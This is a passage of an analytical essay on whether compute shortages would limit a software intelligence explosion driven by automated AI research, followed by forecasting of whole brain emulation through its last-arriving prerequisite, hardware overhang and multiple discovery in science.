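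The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. These are guesses by a very small group, but they suggest that better judgment gets more progress out of the same chips.

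Economists tend to find that labor and capital replace each other more easily over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new balance of inputs. Davidson thinks automated researchers might invent these in days rather than decades. He also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the idea that enough AI systems could in principle do an experiment's calculations by reasoning through them. He admits that this is impractical. It also would not help a company short of chips, because the AI systems run on chips too and would surely use far more of them than the experiment.

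A more important argument is that research needs experiments, and computing power matters because it makes them possible. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the chips it already has. Labor and experiments would then grow together, and the objection would be much weaker because it assumes that one input stays fixed.

A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs. These experiments grow along with the biggest models, so better algorithms may not let a laboratory run more of them. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough chips to run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.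 If such experiments were a true bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is decent evidence against a very tight bottleneck, but the number of researchers was growing rapidly at the same time and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

Davidson also argues that a laboratory needs only one successful route to better AI. It might extrapolate from tiny experiments, write better software around existing models, or have models produce training data for their successors. The objection works only if computing power limits every route. Davidson discussed with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labor, such as stopping bad experiments early or optimizing every piece of software they use. He then judged any cap below 10 implausible and a cap below 30 somewhat implausible, and inferred that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0. But the calculation was supposed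 to find the cap. Because Davidson estimated the cap by judgment and worked backward to r, the formula adds no further support for his estimate.

He concludes that computing power probably won't block an explosion in its early stages, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He also says that values of r between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table suggests that they matter sooner. With a thousand times the labor, research goes 10 times as fast if r is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if r is 0, and only theaster rate leaves a comfortable margin for the explosion he defines.

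### Objections from readers

Readers of Davidson's argument found further problems with the formula, most of which favor his conclusion. One noted that it treats labor and chips alike, so if unlimited labor can speed up progress only sixfold, the same limit applies to unlimited chips. By this reader's estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times in 13 years, and the labor force by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. With a low r, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share did not shrink.

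Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula and became more confident that r is above −0.2. He thought it was a much weaker objection to the version in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has not grown enormously, and a company has to spend more and more on chips to keep running the same number.

The same reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think a tenth as fast and whose best researchers only match OpenAI's median employee. If this company would make progress ten times more slowly, it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped exactly at the level of OpenAI's staff. Davidson considered this the best argument against the near-frontier version. A skeptic can answer that the aliens would leave most of their chips idle, while real researchers constantly ask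 for more. That answer is reasonable, but it shows only that extra chips are valuable now. Extra researchers could be valuable too, and the high salaries that AI companies pay suggest that they are.

Davidson also raised the possibility that research depends on how many experiments can be run one after another in a week. In that case extra chips would not help much either. The limit would be serial depth, as in Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, and would remain even if chips were free.

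### Four laboratories and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace these borrowed estimates with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company tries to do its research as cheaply as possible. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy far more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

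They ran this test in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that elasticity, if computing power became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company would use about 380 times as much of it per employee. If this estimate is right, chips and researchers can easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

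In the other version, they assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest models, so they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

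The results diverge because computing power became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest training run uses 30 times as many calculations, an experiment that uses 1% as many calculations as that run costs three times as much as before. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the price was falling, they were substituting computing for labor because it was cheaper, but if the price was rising, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

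It is hard to tell from the data which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A consistent error in the ratio would not matter. But as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, the frontier version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. In their favor, if the raw-compute version were correct, the size of the largest training run should have made no difference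 to its result, but it made a large difference.

The elasticity affects whether automated research can cause an explosion. In the standard research equation, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ describes how well research can be done in parallel. If the elasticity is above 1, automated research can cause an explosion when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, they calculate that an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. That is hard to believe, since progress would then have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers.

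Online readers found a gap in this reasoning. Whitfill and Wu had assumed that better algorithms increase the number of automated researchers but not the number of experiments. If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, progress on a fixed number of experiments fizzles out, because φ is less than 1. But if better algorithms double the experiments whenever they double the researchers, neither input holds back the other. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1 even when the elasticity is low, and these numbers meet it. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this changed their view, but noted that the argument does not hold if frontier models keep growing as algorithms improve, since each experiment then grows too. A company could avoid that for a while by training models of the same ability with less and less computing power.

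So the elasticity is less decisive than it first appeared. Much also depends on whether automated researchers can learn what they need from experiments that get cheaper, and companies' past spending provides little evidence about that.

### When the loop sustains itself

In September 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Trammell and six other economists published a different approach. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the whole feedback loop is, without first working out the exact formula for research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs.

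Their condition concerns what happens when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If this raises the amount of improvement made in the next period by more than 1%, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. Otherwise, growth slows. The effect has two parts:

direct effect of better algorithms + (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on research) > 1

The direct effect covers all the ways existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In traditional industries it is well below 1. The product in brackets is the feedback loop through AI itself. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and each 1% gain in capabilities raises research output by 0.35%. The total is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage halves the effect of capabilities on research, the total falls to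 0.75, and AI continues to improve itself but more and more slowly.

Several shortages could weaken the loop in this way. People could remain necessary if AI systems lack judgment about which research is worth doing. A company could run short of chips for running experiments, running automated researchers or training the final model. Good data could also run out, though economists and AI researchers disagree about this. Some think most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data, while others argue that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the data they have.

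The shortage of chips for training is the least obvious bottleneck. Much algorithmic progress has helped large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only until it equals the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but any further improvement is useless until the company has more chips. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because chips were becoming plentiful. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed number of chips.

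To estimate the loop's current strength, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15% in the paper's logarithmic units.

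The evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same range would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect each point to raise productivity more as AI improves.

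The conclusion depends strongly on how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress combined. With research effort still tripling, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the engineers' estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that the loop was not obviously sustaining itself by the summer of 2026, but it doesn't establish how close the loop was to doing so.

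### More tasks and cheaper thinking

A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked more closely at the chips that run automated researchers. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. In its model, a software intelligence explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

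Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 researchers. If the AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the same 1,000 automated researchers are spread across more tasks. If it needs only a thousandth of the computing power but can still do only half the tasks, the people doing the other half become the bottleneck. Greater efficiency therefore has the same effect as adding automated researchers, and with a fixed stock of chips it is the only way to add them.

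Tadepalli measures each kind of progress as a return on research. A return above 1 means each doubling of cumulative research produces more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate, 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, by the growth rate of research labor, 0.86, and gets 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Counting only the part of this progress that came from software, he gets a return of 3.45.

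Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across the ranges in the published evidence, efficiency was sufficient in 56% of his simulations, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are mainly useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. One of his sources implies that the cost of running AI of a fixed quality falls about threefold each year, not counting cheaper hardware. In another, the gains that help models of every size are only about 9% a year. The first rate would give a return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

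The model leaves out experiments entirely, as Tadepalli points out. It assumes that research needs thinking and that chips matter because they supply it. So the objection that Davidson, Whitfill and Wu set out to assess could still be right even if both returns were well above 1. The model also never automates research completely, and it treats superhuman judgment as merely cheaper work. Leaving out experiments makes an explosion look easier, while the other two simplifications probably make it look harder.

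The numbers in the two autumn papers conflict less than they seem to, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop has recently been strong enough, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over tasks and getting cheaper at the estimated rates.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

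Fifteen of the researchers also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can easily produce large numbers of them. A laboratory that can't tell good ideas from bad has to test more of them, which makes computing power scarcer. An AI system with excellent judgment would therefore relieve the shortage of computing power as well as the shortage of good judgment.

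The interviews are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what limits progress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and did not ask them to measure anything. Researchers at the leading companies more often saw a clear path to automated research than academics did, which may reflect inside knowledge, a shared culture or both. The interviews also took place before AI's contribution to research grew quickly in 2026.

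### Code, research and capability

By late 2026, laboratories had begun to publish their own evidence, but they measured different things. A company that writes more code may not complete more research, and one that completes more research may not improve its models more, because each stage depends on steps that the previous one does not include.

Code output has grown fastest. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, separates engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, from research. It found that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae reported that an October securities filing put the daily figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two measures may not be identical. Suppose writing code once took 20% of the time needed for a research project, and the project needs no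 more code than before. Writing it 8 times as fast shortens the project by 17.5%, and writing it 45 times as fast shortens it by 19.6%, only about 2 percentage points more.

When AI speeds up coding, another step becomes the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic this step was human code review, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The review backlog shows that writing code is no longer the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that computing power is.

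In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli describes the method, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. That share grew very quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if the automated work wasn't holding up the rest.

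Anthropic seems to expect computing power to become the bottleneck eventually. Its June report describes three scenarios, and in the one where AI fully takes over its own development, only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI decided to devote 100 times the earlier share of its research compute to coding AI. The earlier share must have been 1% or less, so the company may have been making up for having used too little. But it could have used those chips to run experiments, and it evidently thought more automated labor was worth more than those experiments.

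People usually care about how quickly models become more capable, and reports on this conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and investment in its organization. We would expect this if computing power were the bottleneck, though a single model is weak evidence.

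A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements can both be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI is doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady, or if the effect became noticeable only in the autumn. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than an index, even one that outsiders can't inspect.

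OpenAI's data look quite different. In November 2026 it published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. The text was OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

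The sevenfold faster fall in loss is the strongest public sign of acceleration, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that computing power already tightly limits progress. But it does not mean that useful abilities are improving seven times faster. A model can also get better at predicting one company's code in ways that do little for its other work. And the record does not show how much of the improvement came from automated researchers rather than from better data, human ideas or additional chips.

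An earlier acceleration in AI progress shows how hard it is to identify a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Companies were also using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These changes came within a few months of one another, so the data cannot show which mattered most. One of the paper's four measures, based on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

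None of this evidence comes from a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so any recent gain from automated research came while computing power was growing rapidly. The tight caps in Davidson's table apply only when labor grows while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Laboratories could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, perhaps using AI systems instead of extra people to reduce the cost. They also suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. But in Davidson's formula, doubling the researchers gives nearly the same result whether the speedup is eventually capped at 32 times or has no limit. With a thousand times as many researchers,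 the difference would be easy to see, because research would go 10 times as fast with the cap and 32 times as fast without it. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but one might be able to run that many copies of an AI system for a few days. The experiment would have to account for the chips those copies used.

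## Which prerequisite arrives last

An AI company that runs short of chips can order more, but other technologies depend on things that nobody has invented yet, often several at once. To copy a human brain onto a computer, for example, a team would need a way to scan the brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer that could run the model. The team could not make a working copy until it had all three.

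The technology therefore arrives no earlier than the latest of its prerequisites. If three prerequisites become available at times X₁, X₂ and X₃, the earliest possible arrival time is

T = max(X₁, X₂, X₃)

The critical path applies here too, with each invention as a separate branch. Nobody knows how long each branch will take, and that uncertainty makes the expected date later.

### Why averages give too early a date

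Suppose the three prerequisites are independent, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 30 years from now. A specialist in each field gives an average estimate of 20 years, so a forecaster predicts that the technology will arrive within 20 years. That prediction is correct only if all three prerequisites arrive in the first half of their range, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

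On average, the last of the three prerequisites arrives after 25 years. Three random dates divide the 20-year range into four gaps that average 5 years each, so the latest date falls, on average, 5 years before the end of the range. With n prerequisites, the average is 10 + 20 × n/(n + 1) years.

| Number of prerequisites | Average arrival of each | Average arrival of the last | Chance that all are ready by year 20 |
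|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 50% |
| 2 | 20 years | 23.3 years | 25% |
| 3 | 20 years | 25 years | 12.5% |
| 5 | 20 years | 26.7 years | 3% |
| 10 | 20 years | 28.2 years | 0.1% |

The specialists made no mistakes, but combining their averages introduced an error, because a prerequisite that arrives early can't make up for one that arrives late.

The size of the error depends on how the dates are related. If all three inventions depend on the same funding decision and always arrive together, the average for the technology is still 20 years. If one prerequisite is certain to arrive last, its own average is the right forecast for the technology. The error is largest when several prerequisites have uncertain, unrelated dates that are similar on average.

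Alternatives make a technology arrive sooner. If any one of the three inventions is enough, the technology arrives with the earliest of them, after 15 years on average. A forecaster who lists everything a technology needs, but forgets that some items have substitutes, will predict a date that is too late.

### Making one prerequisite earlier

Suppose somebody finds a way to bring X₁ forward by a day. If X₁ would have arrived last, the technology comes a day sooner. If another prerequisite would have arrived last, the date doesn't change. So the expected gain is one day multiplied by the probability that X₁ is last:

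expected gain ≈ time saved on the prerequisite × probability that it arrives last

In the example each prerequisite has a one-in-three chance of being last, so bringing one forward by a month advances the expected date by about ten days. This makes the delay test usable when nobody knows the dates. The probabilities must add up to 1 (ignoring ties), so anyone who raises the probability that their own field is last must lower it for at least one other field.

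The rule works only for small changes, because a prerequisite becomes less likely to arrive last as it moves earlier.

| X₁ moved earlier by | Technology arrives earlier by, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 years |
| 5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 years | 1.7 years |

If X₁ is moved 20 years earlier, it always arrives before the other two prerequisites, so moving it even earlier saves no more time. Moving X₁ five years later delays the technology by 2.3 years on average, about twice as much time as moving it five years earlier would save.

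### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) applies this reasoning to whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain and running a one-to-one model of it on a computer. Sandberg gives four conditions: computers must be powerful enough, some project must be able to afford them, a scanner must capture a whole human brain in enough detail, and neuroscientists must know how to turn the scan into a working model.

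Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, generated 100,000 scenarios by computer. In each one, the program picked at random how much detail an emulation needs, which fixed the computing power required. It then picked a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for the future price of computing, based on past prices but eventually levelling off. The hardware date was the first year the budget could buy enough power, so this one date covered the first two conditions.

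For the other two conditions, the program picked a year within the next 30 for serious, large-scale research to begin. Scanning took ten years from then, give or take ten. The neuroscience started in the same year, but the time it took had a standard deviation of 30 years because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. Emulation arrived when the last of the three conditions was met.

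Only 2.4% of the successful scenarios had emulation before 2040. A quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. These figures are based on computing data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. An earlier version was based on data from the economist William Nordhaus.

| Computing data | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Hardware never good enough |
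|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% of scenarios |
| Nordhaus | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% of scenarios |

The Nordhaus data give an earlier median date for emulation, even though computing power levels off sooner in those scenarios. Emulation therefore never arrives if the brain turns out to be hard to simulate. The median counts only the scenarios that succeed, and those tend to be the ones in which the brain is easy to simulate.

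Because a fifth of the scenarios fail, the model gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064, not even odds. With the Nordhaus data, the chance by 2059 is about 25%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a probability of about 50% by 2064 without mentioning that this applies only to the scenarios that succeed, and credits it to a roadmap that Sandberg wrote with Nick Bostrom in 2008.

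The percentages for which prerequisite arrives last appear to cover only successful scenarios. Within those, the change of dataset seems to move the main bottleneck from hardware to neuroscience. If we add the scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough, hardware is the obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the first dataset and 67% with the second. The datasets differ mainly in how often hardware arrives late and how often it never becomes good enough.

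Based on each prerequisite's probability of arriving last, a breakthrough that brought the neuroscience forward by a year would advance emulation by about four months with the first dataset and six with the second. A similar breakthrough in scanning would advance it by one month and two months, respectively. Starting the large-scale research a year earlier would advance emulation more than either breakthrough, by about five months with the first dataset and eight with the second, because it would bring both the neuroscience and scanning forward.

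Sandberg also tried a version in which computing improves at a steady exponential rate. The median moved from 2064 to 2115, and hardware generally arrived last, because the long-run trend is slower than the progress computers made after 2000. He warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The half-century shift from changing one curve supports his warning.

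### What emulation is waiting for now

Attempts to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans* offer a small test of which prerequisite comes last. The worm has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a single chip of the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers have thus had the wiring diagram and enough computing power for at least a simple model for some forty years, but nobody has produced a full emulation. They still lack good data on what the worm's neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them, for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move.

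*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also concluded that models of larger brains are short of data and that processing power is no longer the main hardware problem. A Chinese team has already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, and the team had to guess the wiring from coarse brain scans. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* presented a simulator that handles about 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain.

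The remaining hardware limits are memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Sandberg left memory out of his model because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing power was. His list of prerequisites was sensible, but he was wrong about which part of the hardware would arrive last.

Scanning has advanced a great deal for small brains but hardly at all for whole human brains. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of fruit flies, whose brains have roughly 140,000 neurons. The largest human sample scanned in comparable detail is about one cubic millimeter, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes. Sandberg's model put no limit on the scanning budget, which may be why scanning so rarely came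 last.

A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a model needs. When a map of the male fruit fly's whole central nervous system came out in 2026, hobbyists built virtual flies that appeared to play video games. Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from the senses to movement. The map shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong or fast each connection is, or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

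It is also hard to know when a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, without a fly's brain. Realistic behavior is therefore weak evidence of a successful brain emulation, and researchers will need better tests before they can say the last prerequisite has arrived.

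Zanichelli and colleagues think that complete recordings of single neurons will probably never be possible in humans. Researchers would instead have to study small animals to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Nobody knows whether that will work well enough. In Sandberg's terms, hardware is now less likely to arrive last, and the last prerequisite will probably be either neuroscience or scanning.

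Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. It makes sense to allow more room for delay than for early arrival, because the project needs everything on a long list to go right, and the human date also assumes that emulating a much smaller brain succeeds first.

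AI has already greatly reduced what was the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain, the human work of correcting traced neurons. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut such work by a factor of about 80. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the corrections would cost roughly $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging. Making them free would then save less than half of the remaining cost.

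Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project nearly as much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The scan also destroys the brain, so a team that discovers afterwards that it failed to label an essential molecule has to start again with another brain, however good its software is. If AI takes over scientific research before the late 2040s, human emulation will probably come later, delayed mainly by laboratory work.

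### Overhang

While a technology lacks its last prerequisite, the others often keep improving. This builds up an overhang, a stock of ready inputs that people can use as soon as the missing one arrives. Suppose computing became cheap enough in 2030 to run one human-level AI system for $1 million a year, but nobody knew how to write the software until 2050. If the price of computing halved every two years in between, the same money would run 1,024 (2¹⁰) copies as soon as the software was ready, rather than the one copy it would have run in 2030.

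Sandberg measured this in his emulation scenarios by counting how many emulations $1 million could run when emulation first arrived. If hardware came last, $1 million could run at most one, and as little as a thousandth of one for a billion-dollar project. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the number could be enormous. It was below a thousand in the typical scenario, but in the billions or higher in a quarter of scenarios. Sandberg did not know how seriously to take those extreme cases, which combine an unexpectedly simple brain with decades of waiting.

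The last prerequisite also affects how much warning people get. If hardware arrived last, researchers would emulate mice and monkeys while they waited for computers big enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience arrived last, Sandberg thought a breakthrough might come suddenly, after years of little apparent progress. The present situation looks safer than that because scanning gets harder as brains get bigger, so a working emulation of a fly or mouse would probably give years of warning even though computers are no longer the main obstacle.

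### Early and gradual or late and abrupt

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) used overhang to link the date of an intelligence explosion to its speed. Several well-known researchers had predicted human-level AI from the falling price of computing, assuming that good software would follow cheap hardware. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen whether or not that assumption held.

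Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes the reasoning. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion can grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will pass the necessary level and keep improving for years. When somebody has the missing insight, they can run huge numbers of copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. Salamon (2011) likewise argued that a software-limited AI might think far faster than people from the start.

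So an optimist about software should expect an early and gradual explosion, and a pessimist should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion. He considered the late case more dangerous because few people would be prepared for success after a long disappointment, and there would be little time to make the AI safe.

The evidence available in 2010 suggested that software was the limit. Computers had become about a billion times as powerful since 1970, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg attributed this to serial depth, arguing that new algorithms needed rare insights and slow experiments, so ten thousand researchers could probably not do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

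AI has since developed in a way that looks more like the hardware-limited case. Researchers had been training neural networks with backpropagation, the basic method still in use, since the 1980s. The networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images around 2012, when large datasets and cheap graphics chips were available. After that, companies improved their models by making them larger, using about as much computing power as they could afford. Capabilities rose in many steps over more than a decade, and no single insight accounted for them all.

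But AI progress was much faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power roughly every two years. Training runs grew because companies spent far more on them, and algorithms improved at the same time. In 2012 there was a large overhang of chips and money that nobody was spending on neural networks. Companies took over ten years to use it because they had to learn how to train bigger models and persuade investors to pay for them. An overhang makes a jump possible, but people may take a long time to use it.

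Modern AI also exposes a gap in Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case, which assumed a company that could barely afford its first human-level AI would have few copies. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) it learns from, and about two for each token it writes. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could produce up to 45 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 100,000 copies running day and night at 50 tokens a second each. Chips run less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training, so the real number would be lower, but still very large.

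Even a hardware-limited AI therefore arrives with an overhang of its own. This overhang doesn't support the prediction of a late, sharp explosion, which requires software to lag far behind hardware. In practice the two have advanced together, partly because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. If each prerequisite helps to produce the other, neither can fall far behind, and a late but smooth explosion is easier to imagine than Sandberg thought.

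The abrupt case could still apply to abilities that AI systems don't yet have. If a missing idea delayed fully automated research by a year while AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, capacity would more than triple before the idea arrived. After a five-year delay it would be about 380 times as large, though companies are unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate for an ability that still hasn't arrived.

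### Discoveries made more than once

If prerequisites set the date of an invention, several people should often make it at about the same time, soon after the last prerequisite is ready. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection. At least four astronomers observed sunspots through telescopes around 1611, within a few years of the telescope's invention.

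Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become close to inevitable once their ingredients exist and enough capable people are working. The history of sunspots supports their conclusion. Astronomers could not have studied sunspots in any detail before the telescope, and several of them did soon after it was invented. If any one of these astronomers had been absent, detailed study would have begun at almost the same time.

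In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they had not heard the news and stopped. This is surely true of some discoveries, but the general claim is hard to test because any discovery made only once can be explained away as a case where the others stopped.

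Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. In 179 cases, two people or groups made the same discovery; in 51, three did; and in 17, four did. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance would produce much the same pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Two people would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15.

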